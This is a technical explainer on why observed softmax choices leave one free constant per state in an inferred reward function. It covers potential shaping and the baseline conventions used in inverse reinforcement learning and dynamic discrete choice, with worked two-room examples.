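# Gauge freedom in inferred rewards: why choices do not fix the split between reward and value, and how baselines are chosen

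## Softmax choice, reward and value

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent wants, from a record of the agent's behaviour. In the related field of dynamic discrete choice, economists infer people's preferences from their choices, such as workers' choices among job offers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures and finds that they arrived separately at nearly the same equations. In both fields, many different reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot determine which one the agent has.

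Suppose an agent chooses by the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely. An observer can learn from its choices how its options compare, but not their overall level. An analyst can raise or lower that level, and can move reward between the present step and the value of later states, without changing any choice probability. This part of the ambiguity is called gauge freedom. To report one definite reward function, the analyst has to add a rule for picking it (a baseline convention), and some conclusions then depend on that rule.

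### One choice

An agent using the softmax rule chooses among three options with scores 1, 2 and 3. The rule raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which sum to 30.19, so the agent picks the options with probabilities 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%.

Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities at 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%. Each exponential and their total are multiplied by e^100, which cancels in the division. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the third option is e times as likely as the second whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102.

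A common constant is also the *only* thing that cancels in this way. To see why, take logarithms: the log of an option's probability is its score minus the log of the total. If two lists of scores give the same probabilities, then the gap between the lists, option by option, equals the gap between their two log totals, and that gap is one number for all the options. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) has this proof in general form, with one free constant per state, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on the same fact. Counting gives the same answer. There are three scores, but the three probabilities must sum to 1, which leaves two free numbers to infer them from. (With two options the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise preference, and in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) a term that depends only on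 the prompt drops out for this reason, which leaves scores for a language model's answers without a natural zero.)

Multiplying the scores by a constant other than 1 changes the probabilities because it changes the gaps between the scores. For example, doubling scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 4 and 6 doubles the gaps, and the probabilities become 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%.

This might suggest that choices at least reveal the *size* of the gaps, but they do so only if the analyst already knows how noisy the agent is. The full softmax rule divides each score by a temperature τ before exponentiating:

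π(a) = exp(score(a)/τ) / Σ exp(score(b)/τ), summed over all options b.

As τ falls towards zero, the agent picks the best option every time, and as τ grows, its picks approach uniform randomness. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 at a temperature of 2 give the same choice probabilities as scores of 1, 2 and 3 at a temperature of 1. So an agent with strong preferences and erratic choices looks the same as one with mild preferences and careful choices. If the rewards inferred for one person are twice as spread out as those inferred for another, the first person may have twice as much at stake or may be half as noisy in choosing.

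Setting τ = 1 is the usual way to fix the scale of the scores, and it amounts to choosing a unit. It does not fix their level. An independent measurement of the temperature would also determine the scale, but the additive constant would still be unknown. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) takes the temperature as given in its theorem on what a softmax agent's behaviour determines about reward, and some ambiguity in the reward remains.

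### Choices over time

Most agents of interest choose repeatedly, and their current choices affect the situations they face later. In the standard model, the situation an agent faces when it chooses is the *state* s. Taking an *action* a yields a *reward* r(s,a) and leads, possibly at random, to a next state s'. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the next step relative to the present one. The agent's *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

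The score that enters the softmax rule is now the *Q-value*, which counts the future as well as the present:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')].

Here E is an average over the states to which the action may lead, and V is the *soft value*, the worth of being in a state for an agent that chooses by softmax. It satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp( ( r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] ) / τ ).

We compute the soft value of a state from the values of the actions available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected soft value of the next state. We divide each action's value by the temperature, exponentiate it, and sum the results over the actions. We then take the logarithm of the sum and multiply by the temperature, which returns the result to units of reward.

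The log of summed exponentials is a softened maximum. For the three options above, it is log 30.19, or 3.41, a little more than the best score of 3. Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that at τ = 1 it always lies between the best score and the best score plus the log of the number of options (here, between 3 and 4.10). Adding an option, even a poor one, raises it.

The *advantage* is the Q-value minus the soft value. It equals τ log π(a|s), which is log π(a|s) when τ = 1, so it is the only quantity in the model that an observer who knows the temperature can compute directly from the choice probabilities.

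A small example has all of these in it. An agent lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step it either stays where it is or moves to the other room. Staying in B pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Let γ = 0.5 and τ = 1. The soft values come out at V(A) = 1.765 and V(B) = 2.462, and the rest follows:

| Room | Action | Reward | Q-value | Advantage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0.882 | −0.882 | 41.4% |
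| A | move | 0 | 1.231 | −0.534 | 58.6% |
| B | stay | 1 | 2.231 | −0.231 | 79.4% |
| B | move | 0 | 0.882 | −1.579 | 20.6% |

In room A, both actions give zero reward, but the agent leaves more often than it stays because B is the better place to be. An observer who sees it leave 58.6% of the time can infer that the two Q-values differ by 0.348, but cannot tell from that difference whether B is a good place or the agent finds leaving itself rewarding.

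The reward, discount factor, temperature and the way actions lead to states together determine one set of soft values and one policy. Ambiguity arises only when inferring rewards from choices. Although the soft value appears on both sides of its own equation, Kang proves that the equation has exactly one bounded solution for any bounded reward function. Starting from any guess at the values, each pass through the right-hand side multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the two-room example, the error at least halves with each pass.

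In this setting too, multiplying every reward and the temperature by the same positive number k leaves every choice probability unchanged. The new equation is solved by k times the old soft value, so every Q-value is also multiplied by k and its ratio to the temperature stays the same.

### Two routes to the same rule

So far we have assumed the softmax rule without justifying it. Economists and machine learning researchers justify it in different ways, and both derivations are short enough to give in full (at τ = 1).

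An agent that simply maximised its Q-value would do the same thing every time it was in the same state, but real people don't. The economists' version of softmax choice explains this by giving the agent passing tastes that the observer cannot see. Each time the agent chooses, every action a gets a random shock ε(a) on top of its Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Its choices look random only to the observer, who doesn't know the shocks. Rawat and Rust trace this approach to McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to choices over time in 1987.

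Let the shocks be independent across actions and dates, each with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. A Gumbel variable with location m falls below x with probability exp(−e^−(x−m)). The total for action a is then a Gumbel variable whose location is Q(s,a), apart from a constant common to all the actions. Write S for the sum of exp Q(s,a) over the actions. The chance that action a comes out on top is the chance that its total lands at some x while all the others fall below x, added up over every x:

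∫ exp(Q(s,a)) e^−x exp(−S e^−x) dx = exp(Q(s,a)) / S.

The substitution t = e^−x turns the integral into a plain exponential one, which gives the softmax rule. The highest total is also a Gumbel variable, with location log S, and if the shocks have mean zero, its mean is exactly log S. This mean is the soft value, which is the total the agent expects from the state before it knows its shocks. Substituting the soft value into the definition of the Q-value gives the soft Bellman equation.

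The Gumbel distribution is used for convenience. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive, along with the assumption that shocks are independent over time, and they attribute its popularity to the closed-form formulas it yields. Normally distributed shocks yield no such formulas. Choices would fail to determine the constant under any other distribution too, because adding the same amount to every action's total doesn't change which action has the highest total.

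In machine learning the usual starting point is the work of Ziebart. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The bonus lets the model treat a suboptimal action as a random mistake, so every imperfect demonstration has some probability. The entropy is *causal*, meaning that at each step it counts only the randomness of the action, given what the agent knows by then. A bonus for the randomness of the whole history would also reward the agent for choosing actions with uncertain outcomes.

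In a given state this agent picks a probability q(a) for each action so as to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σ q(a) log q(a),

where the second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a multiplier η. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives Q(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0. So q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a), and this is the softmax rule again. Then log q(a) = Q(s,a) − log S, and on putting that back into the objective everything cancels except log S. The soft value is the same as before and so is the Bellman equation. Kang states the equivalence as a theorem: for the same reward function and discount factor, mean-zero Gumbel shocks of unit scale and an entropy bonus with unit weight give the same Q-values, the same policy, and the same distribution over everything an observer could record.

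For the three options from earlier, the agent's average score is 2.58 and the entropy of its choices is 0.83, which add up to the soft value of 3.41. In the economists' account, the same 0.83 is the average shock on the option the agent chooses. In general, the average shock on a chosen action is minus the log of its probability. The agent takes the worst option only 9% of the time, when that option's shock is large, and the shock then averages 2.41.

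The interpretations of the equations differ in what they imply about how well off the agent is. An agent that takes the lowest-scored option got what it wanted at that moment if the shocks are real tastes, but lost out if the randomness represents mistakes. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. They mention a third interpretation, due to Matejka and McKay, in which entropy measures the cost of learning about the options, though that model covers only a single choice. Records of states and actions cannot be used to distinguish these interpretations, because they all imply the same softmax probabilities.

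The derivation from shocks also assumes that their mean is zero, which is already a baseline convention, though few people would think of it as one. Kang shows that if the shocks have mean μ instead, every Q-value rises by γμ/(1−γ), every soft value rises by μ/(1−γ), and the policy doesn't change. In the two-room example, a mean of 1 adds 1 to each Q-value and 2 to each soft value, and the agent still leaves room A 58.6% of the time. Keeping the mean at zero and raising every reward by 1 also adds 2 to each soft value and leaves the policy unchanged, but the Q-values then rise by 2 because they include the present step's extra unit.

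### Where the word "gauge" comes from

Physicists say a description has gauge freedom when some of its quantities can be changed without changing anything measurable. Voltage is a familiar example. A voltmeter measures the difference in voltage between two points. Engineers assign zero volts to one point in a circuit, called ground, but they could assign it a thousand volts and add a thousand to the value at every other point, and every lamp would burn as before. Choosing one of these equivalent descriptions is called fixing the gauge.

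*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formally compares potential shaping, a change of reward introduced by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, with gauge transformations in mechanics. Physics had already inspired the name "potential shaping", but Jenner and colleagues write that nobody had explored the comparison formally before. In mechanics, a certain kind of term can be added to the function that determines how a system moves. This changes the total along any path by an amount that depends only on where the path begins and ends, and the motion stays the same. Potential shaping changes the total reward along a path in the same way, and in that sense it is a gauge transformation. Jenner and colleagues grant that the analogy is far from perfect, since time in mechanics is continuous and its systems are deterministic, while agents usually act in discrete steps and chance often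 affects what happens.

More recently, Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, applies the term "gauge freedom" to the split between reward and value. Adding any amount that depends only on the context to both the reward and the value of that context leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) uses the term for a simpler shift, in which every reward rises by (1−γ)c and every value by c. With γ = 0.5 and c = 2, this adds one unit of enjoyment at every step.

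Voltages in a connected circuit share a single free constant, whereas a softmax agent has one for every state. The states are still linked, because the value of room B enters the Q-value of moving there from room A. If the value of B rises by 1 and the rewards in A stay the same, the agent will leave A for B more often. To keep its behaviour the same, the reward for moving has to fall by exactly γ.

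## How reward and value can shift together without changing behaviour

The same adjustment works for all states at once. Choose any number c(s) for each state, raise the soft value of each state by its c(s), and change the rewards to match:

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')], with V'(s) = V(s) + c(s).

Acting in state s now earns an extra c(s), whichever action the agent takes, and each action costs the discounted extra that the agent can expect in the next state. The new Q-values are then:

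Q'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')] + γE[V(s') + c(s')] = Q(s,a) + c(s).

The terms in γE[c(s')] cancel, so the value of every action in state s rises by c(s) and the choice probabilities stay the same. The log of the summed exponentials also rises by c(s), so V + c is the soft value under the new rewards. Gleave and Toyer give essentially this proof.

The argument shows that these shifts leave behaviour unchanged. It doesn't rule out other changes of reward that do the same, or establish whether someone who sees only the policy could narrow down the values in some other way.

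### Any values will do

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, settled both points. Take a policy with full support, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability in every state. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces this policy and has v as its soft value:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

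(At a temperature other than 1, log π(a|s) is multiplied by τ.)

Half of the proof is a rearrangement. Because the advantage equals log π(a|s), any agent with reward r and soft value V satisfies

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

Solving for r gives the formula, with V in place of v. Any reward function that produces the policy must therefore have this form, so the policy and the soft value together determine the reward. We can check this with the γ = 0.5 example, where the value of B was 2.462 and the log-probability of staying in B was −0.231. The formula gives −0.231 + 2.462 − 0.5 × 2.462 = 1, which is the reward for staying in B that we began with.

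The other half takes more work. We made v up, and we have to show that it really is the soft value of the reward we built from it. Cao and colleagues write g(s) for the gap between the true soft value and v(s). Putting the constructed reward into the soft Bellman equation gives

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]).

By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The right-hand side is therefore at most an average of exp(γg(s')) over the possible next states, which cannot exceed the exponential of γ times the largest gap. Applying the equation at the state where the gap is largest shows that this gap is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the largest gap cannot be positive. For instance, if it were 2 and γ were 0.9, the equation would require it to be at most 1.8, which is a contradiction.

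At the state where the gap is smallest, Jensen's inequality gives a bound in the other direction. The smallest gap is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative. The gap is then zero everywhere and v is the soft value. The advantages equal log π(a|s) by construction, so the agent follows the policy we started with. (The proof can do without Jensen's inequality. Whatever the action, γE[g(s')] lies between γ times the smallest gap and γ times the largest, and both bounds follow from that.)

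Full support, meaning that every action has nonzero probability, matters because the log of zero is minus infinity. A softmax agent with finite rewards always meets this condition.

The theorem also shows that no other change to the reward leaves the policy unchanged. If two reward functions produce the same policy in the same environment, subtracting one's formula from the other's cancels the log-probabilities and leaves c(s) − γE[c(s')], where c is the difference between the two soft values. The set of all reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities in a given environment, called the equivalence class, therefore consists of one reward function and all its shifts.

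Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to infer. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k−1) independent numbers. This leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each state. In a problem with 100 states and 10 actions, the policy provides 900 numbers for 1,000 unknown rewards.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce this n, because Cao and colleagues already assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the temperature and the exact policy. With a long enough record, counting how often the agent takes each action in each state only gets an observer very close to that policy. If the agent never reaches some state, the observer can't estimate its action probabilities there, and the rewards in that state can be anything.

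When the reward also depends on where an action leads, it can change in one more way without changing behaviour. Suppose an action leads to either room with equal chance. A reward of 2 for landing in A and 0 for landing in B has the same average as a reward of 1 in both cases, and only the average enters the Q-value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that, for a softmax policy of the kind used here, such redistribution and the shift by c are the only changes to the reward that leave the policy the same. Averaging the reward over next states, so that it can be written as r(s,a), removes the redistribution. The theorem also holds for an agent that values the future as a perfect maximiser would and uses softmax only to pick its present action.

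### Two rooms and three sets of rewards

Return to rooms A and B, now from the observer's side. We know that γ = 0.9, that moving always succeeds, and that the agent moves 75% of the time when it is in A and 20% of the time when it is in B. We don't know the rewards. The formula gives a complete set for any values we care to assign to the rooms:

| Room | Action | Probability | Reward if v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | Reward if v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 | Reward if v(A) = 10, v(B) = 0 |
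|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 25% | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.39 |
| A | move | 75% | −0.29 | −9.29 | 9.71 |
| B | stay | 80% | −0.22 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| B | move | 20% | −1.61 | 8.39 | −10.61 |

Suppose B is worth 10 and A is worth 0. The log of 0.75 is −0.29, and moving from A leads to a room with a discounted value of 9, so the reward for moving must be −0.29 − 9 = −9.29. The Q-value of moving is then −9.29 + 9 = −0.29, and the Q-value of staying is −1.39. Their exponentials are 0.75 and 0.25, the required probabilities of moving and staying.

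The three sets of rewards suggest very different agents. If B is worth 10, the agent hates the trip from A to B and makes it for what follows, mostly a large reward for leaving B. If A is worth 10, the agent loves leaving A and hates leaving B. Yet all three agents would behave identically, however long we watched them.

Some comparisons between routes are unaffected by the shift. An agent starting in A can be in A two steps later by staying put twice or by going to B and returning. The discounted reward for going and returning is higher by 0.90 in all three cases. For example, if B is worth 10, the round trip totals −9.29 + 0.9 × 8.39 = −1.74 and staying twice totals −1.39 × 1.9 = −2.63. A shift changes a route's total by c at its start minus the discounted c at its end, so it cancels when the routes being compared have the same length, start and end.

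### The log-probability as a reward

With v = 0, the formula reduces to r(s,a) = log π(a|s), the simplest member of the class. Every state has the same value, so the agent's choices depend only on immediate reward. All the rewards are negative because the probabilities are below 1. In room A they average −0.56 per step, and adding the entropy of the agent's choices there, 0.56, gives a soft value of zero.

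An analyst can write down the advantage as a reward without knowing the discount factor or how actions lead to states. Some learning methods produce this reward whether or not their users intend it. Gleave and Toyer analyse adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains one network to imitate an expert and another to tell the expert's actions from the imitator's. The second network estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as exp f / (exp f + π), where π is the imitator's probability for the action and f is a learned function. Once the imitation is perfect, the best estimate is one half for every action, so exp f must equal π. The function f, which a user might hope to read as the expert's reward, is then the log of the expert's policy, which is the expert's advantage. If f is used as the reward, its advantage is f again.

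Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect the log-probability reward to behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to demonstrations without inferring a reward. They prove that, in problems with a fixed number of steps, fitting a class of policies by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards τ log π. The equivalence holds both with unlimited data and on any finite sample. A method that can choose freely among these rewards therefore learns only what it would have learned by behavioural cloning. Inverse reinforcement learning can add information when the analyst restricts the rewards in advance, for instance to weighted sums of a few features, but that information comes from the restriction.

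Cao and colleagues suspect that the early maximum-entropy approach makes a similar assumption. That approach gives a whole history a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They read this as making the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, as if all states had the same value and the agent never looked ahead. This reading seems too strong when outcomes are certain and there is no discounting. The values of the states along the way then cancel, so they needn't be equal. Gleave and Toyer treat the maximum-entropy and causal-entropy methods as equivalent when outcomes are certain.

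The theorem gives no reason to prefer v = 0 to any other choice, so whether log π should be the baseline convention is a separate question.

### Raising every value by the same amount

The constant shift mentioned earlier adds (1−γ)c to every reward and c to every value. It is the case in which c is the same in every state. With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, every reward rises by 1. If we start from the log-probability rewards, the reward for moving becomes 0.71 in A and −0.61 in B. The reward for moving out of A has changed from negative to positive, so choices don't fix even the sign of a reward.

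*Relative Value Learning* uses the fact that adding the same constant to every state's value does not affect decisions. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network called a critic to estimate the value of each state, here the expected reward without an entropy bonus. The method replaces the critic with a network that takes two states and predicts the difference between their values. The network encodes both states, subtracts one encoding from the other and applies a set of weights with no constant term, so swapping the states flips the sign of the prediction and any shared constant cancels out. Its training target is the difference between the two rewards plus γ times the predicted difference between the values of the two next states. For a fixed policy, the true value differences are the only solution to this recursion.

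The algorithm still needs advantages. To calculate them from differences in value, the method sets the value of the first state in each recorded stretch of play to zero. This shifts the values but not the rewards, so each one-step advantage estimate is off by (1−γ)C, where C is the first state's true value. The error doesn't depend on the agent's action, so it doesn't bias learning, but it adds noise that grows with the square of C. To reduce the noise, the method compares the starting states with one another and gives each stretch its own offset.

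In tests on 49 Atari games, with ten training runs per game, the widely used algorithm PPO scored higher with the new critic than with its ordinary one on 30 games. PPO with the new critic also beat Direct Advantage Estimation, which learns advantages without a value function, on 37. Results varied widely between games, with the mean score rising from about 37,000 to 139,000 on Video Pinball and falling from about 4,400 to 1,200 on Centipede. A fair coin tossed 49 times gives at least 30 heads about 8% of the time, so the win over the ordinary critic is weak evidence that learning differences works better. The results are decent evidence that a critic can work without absolute values, at least for PPO on games with a fixed set of actions.

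### Potential shaping and the perfect maximiser

Ng, Harada and Russell studied the same kind of shift in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), more than twenty years before Cao and colleagues' theorem, but for a different reason. Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, and a careless addition can change what the agent learns to do.

Suppose that staying in B earns a reward of 1 per step, nothing else earns a reward, and γ = 0.9. An agent that always takes the best action goes to B and stays there. To get it to B sooner, the designer adds a reward of 5 for moving from A to B. Starting from A, moving to B and staying there is now worth 14. Going back and forth forever is worth about 26, because the agent collects the 5 on every second step, so it never settles in B.

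Ng and colleagues avoid this by building the extra reward from a potential Φ, a function of the state:

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

If Φ(A) is 0 and Φ(B) is 5.56, moving to B still adds 5 to the reward, but moving back now subtracts 5.56, and each step spent in B subtracts 0.56. The trip from A to B and back adds 5 − 0.9 × 5.56 = 0, so the agent again goes to B and stays.

The Φ form has the opposite sign to r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')], so c = −Φ. Raising Φ(s) makes arriving at s more rewarding and lowers the value of being there, whereas raising c(s) raises that value. Gleave and Toyer use the Φ form, while Cao and colleagues' formula has the same sign as c. In the two-room table, the rewards with B worth 10 are the log-probability rewards shaped with Φ(B) = −10. An analyst who put +10 into the Φ formula by mistake would end up with B worth −10. The policy would still be correct,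 so checking the agent's behaviour wouldn't reveal the error.

Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged because the potential terms cancel along a path. The potential added when the agent arrives in a state is subtracted, with the same discount, when it next acts. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, plus a final term that discounting shrinks to zero on an endless path. When episodes end, the potential of the final state needs its own condition. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, which preserves the whole ranking of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the converse, that potential shaping is the only change of reward that adds the same constant to every path from a given start.

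The shaping reward from a loop need not be zero, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the occasional claim that it is. With the potentials above, going from B to A and back adds −5.56 + 0.9 × 5 = −1.06. Staying in B for two steps also adds −1.06, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, and that no other change to the rewards does, apart from multiplying them by a positive constant, unless one assumes more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the first result to Porteus in 1975 and credit Ng and colleagues with the partial converse. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends both results to agents with an entropy bonus. For those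 agents, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant can change the optimal policy if the temperature is fixed.

Behaviour is guaranteed to stay the same in every environment only if the extra reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The rewards in the two-room table don't meet this condition. If B is worth 10, the reward of −9.29 for moving out of A includes −9 for arriving in B. If the door began to stick, the agent would receive that −9 even when it failed to get through. The three columns, which produce exactly the same behaviour while the door works, would then produce different behaviour.

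For a perfect maximiser in one fixed environment, many more changes of reward leave behaviour unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* characterises them all. Each state can be given any value, as long as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals that value for the best actions and is lower, by any amount, for all others. Behaviour doesn't reveal whether a mistake would lower the return by 0.01 or by a million, because the agent never makes it. Cao and colleagues also mention that if all rewards are equal, every action is optimal, so any behaviour fits.

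Suppose there are n states with k actions each, and every state has one best action, which an optimal agent always takes. The values supply n free numbers and the shortfalls of the other actions supply n(k−1) more, so the compatible rewards can vary in all nk directions, though only within limits. For the softmax agent they vary in only n directions, because we can infer how much worse an action is from how often the agent takes it.

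The larger class doesn't carry over to other environments. The original rewards were 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. If the reward for staying in A rises to 0.5, a perfect maximiser in A still leaves at once, since staying forever is worth 5 and going to B is worth 9. But suppose the door sticks, so that each attempt to leave A succeeds only 10% of the time. Under the original rewards the agent keeps trying, because staying in A earns no reward. With 0.5 for staying, an attempt is worth at most 4.95 and staying is worth 5, so the agent stays. A softmax agent would have revealed the difference while the door still worked, by staying in A more often.

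## Choosing a baseline for inferred rewards

A softmax agent's choices leave one free number per state in its rewards. To report a single reward function, an analyst has to add one equation per state, and most of the explicit conventions are versions of the same equation. The analyst picks a reference distribution μ(a|s), which gives the actions in each state weights that sum to 1, and a target g(s). The weighted average reward must then equal the target:

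Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), in every state s.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) both give the rule in this general form. Putting all the weight on one action fixes that action's reward. Equal weights fix the plain average of the rewards in a state, and weights equal to the agent's choice probabilities fix the average reward the agent collects there.

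The distribution μ only selects one reward from an equivalence class and does not describe how the agent behaves. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are penalized for departing from a default policy, and it keeps that default separate from μ. Changing the default, unlike changing μ, generally changes which rewards can explain the behaviour.

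### Why the rule leaves one solution

Every reward function that produces the policy has the form log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]. Substituting this into the rule and rearranging gives

v(s) = g(s) − Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γE_μ[v(s')],

where E_μ averages over the next states when μ picks the action. Suppose two different functions v solved this equation. Subtracting one version from the other removes g and the logarithms and leaves a gap d with d(s) = γE_μ[d(s')]. As in the proof by Cao and colleagues, the largest gap is then at most γ times itself, so it must be zero. A solution also exists, and repeated substitution converges to it, as it does for the soft Bellman equation. With v settled, the formula gives exactly one reward function.

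Unlike the soft Bellman equation, this equation is linear in v, so a computer can solve it directly for a small problem. The rule must hold in *every* state to fix v completely. In the two-room example, setting only the reward for staying in A to zero would fix v(A) but leave v(B) free.

Here are five versions of the rule for the two rooms, with γ = 0.9 and an agent that moves 75% of the time when it is in A and 20% of the time when it is in B:

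| Convention | A: stay | A: move | B: stay | B: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying pays 0 | 0 | 11.57 | 0 | −11.85 |
| Moving pays 0 | −0.47 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Any action that leads to A pays 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Rewards in each room sum to 0 | −0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | −0.66 |
| The agent's average reward is 0 in A and 1 in B | −0.16 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

All five rows produce the same behaviour. The numbers in the top row are much larger than the rest because v(A) is large when the reward for staying is zero. In that case v(A) = −log 0.25 + 0.9 v(A), so v(A) is 13.86, and the same calculation gives 2.23 for v(B). The Q-value of staying in A is −log 0.25, or 1.39, below the soft value of A. An agent that stayed in A forever would incur this shortfall at every step, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the shortfalls sum to 13.86. With γ = 0.5, the same convention would give rewards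 of 2.26 for moving out of A and −2.55 for moving out of B.

Errors in the estimated policy build up in the same way. If the analyst put the chance of staying in A at 24% instead of 25%, the reward for moving out of A would rise from 11.57 to 11.99 under the top row, but only from 0.51 to 0.55 under the sum-to-zero rule. Always staying accumulates the error from one room, while a reference distribution that moves between the rooms spreads the error over both rooms' values, and most of it cancels in the reward.

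### Anchor actions and outside options

The oldest of these conventions sets the reward of one action, the anchor action, in every state. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that if the anchor's reward is zero, the policy, discount factor and transition probabilities determine every Q-value and every other reward. Kang restates their theorem with a short proof. The difference between each action's log-probability and the anchor's equals the difference between their Q-values, a step that goes back to Hotz and Miller in 1993. The linear equation above, with all the weight on the anchor, gives the soft values. Adding the anchor's log-probability to the soft value gives the anchor's Q-value, and the differences then give the other Q-values. Subtracting γE[V(s')] from each Q-value leaves the reward.

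Kang stresses that an anchor is a normalization, not a restriction, because for any policy with full support, some anchored reward function fits it. The drawback is that choice data cannot show that the analyst picked the wrong anchor, so the analyst has to justify the anchor on other grounds.

The usual example is Rust's 1987 model of how Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at a bus company, decided when to replace engines. Kang describes the anchor as engine replacement, at a cost the modeller specifies in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* instead describes a reference action with a reward of zero. If a new engine costs K at every mileage, giving replacement a reward of −K rather than 0 makes little difference, since it just lowers all the other rewards by K as well.

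Replacement is a sensible anchor because the price of a new engine doesn't depend on how worn the old one is. Keeping the old engine would be a poor anchor. Setting its reward to zero at every mileage would assume that running costs never rise with wear, when such a study is usually meant to estimate how they change. The inferred reward for replacement would then have to rise with mileage to explain why the company replaces high-mileage engines more often.

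Economists often use an *outside option* as the anchor, meaning the choice to stay out, such as not buying a product. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) argues that a firm typically earns nothing from a market it doesn't enter or a good it doesn't sell, so zero is a natural value. This seems right when the reward is profit and the firm has no prior stake in the market. It is much less convincing for a firm that already owns a factory there and pays for its upkeep whether or not it produces anything. A doctor can also choose to give no treatment to a healthy patient or to one in severe pain, but it would be strange to assign both choices the same immediate reward. If the analyst knows how the reward for inaction varies by state, g(s) can include that variation, but otherwise setting it to zero in every state is arbitrary.

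The anchor can also differ between states. For example, the status quo is to continue for a patient who already takes a drug and not to start for one who doesn't. The third row of the table has an anchor of this kind, since the action that leads to A is staying in one room and moving in the other. This convention makes sense if the analyst has reason to think that A is worth nothing and that moving there carries no penalty.

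### Averages and measured outcomes

The sum-to-zero rule gives all the actions in a state equal weight and sets g to zero. Its main advantage is that nobody has to single out an action. But it makes the average reward across actions the same in every state, and there is seldom any reason to believe that.

The average also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. Suppose there are two doors between the rooms, the agent uses them equally often, and the analyst records them as separate actions. The agent moves between the rooms exactly as before, but under the sum-to-zero rule the reward for staying in B rises from 0.66 to 1.16, and the reward for moving out of A falls from 0.51 for the single "move" action to 0.02 for each door.

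Sometimes an analyst knows more about the long-run results of a policy than about the reward for any single step. In medicine, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests, historical outcome data could set the level relative to standard care. Let h(s) be the expected discounted reward from following the reference policy μ from state s onwards, without an entropy bonus. Fixing h is the same as using the rule with

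g(s) = h(s) − γE_μ[h(s')].

If h is 10 in both rooms, the average reward under μ has to be 1 in each. If h is 10 in A and 0 in B, and μ always moves to the other room, the average reward has to be 10 in A and −9 in B. Good records of how people fare under μ justify a convention like this. Without such records, the analyst is only choosing numbers for h, and setting h to zero everywhere gives g = 0 again.

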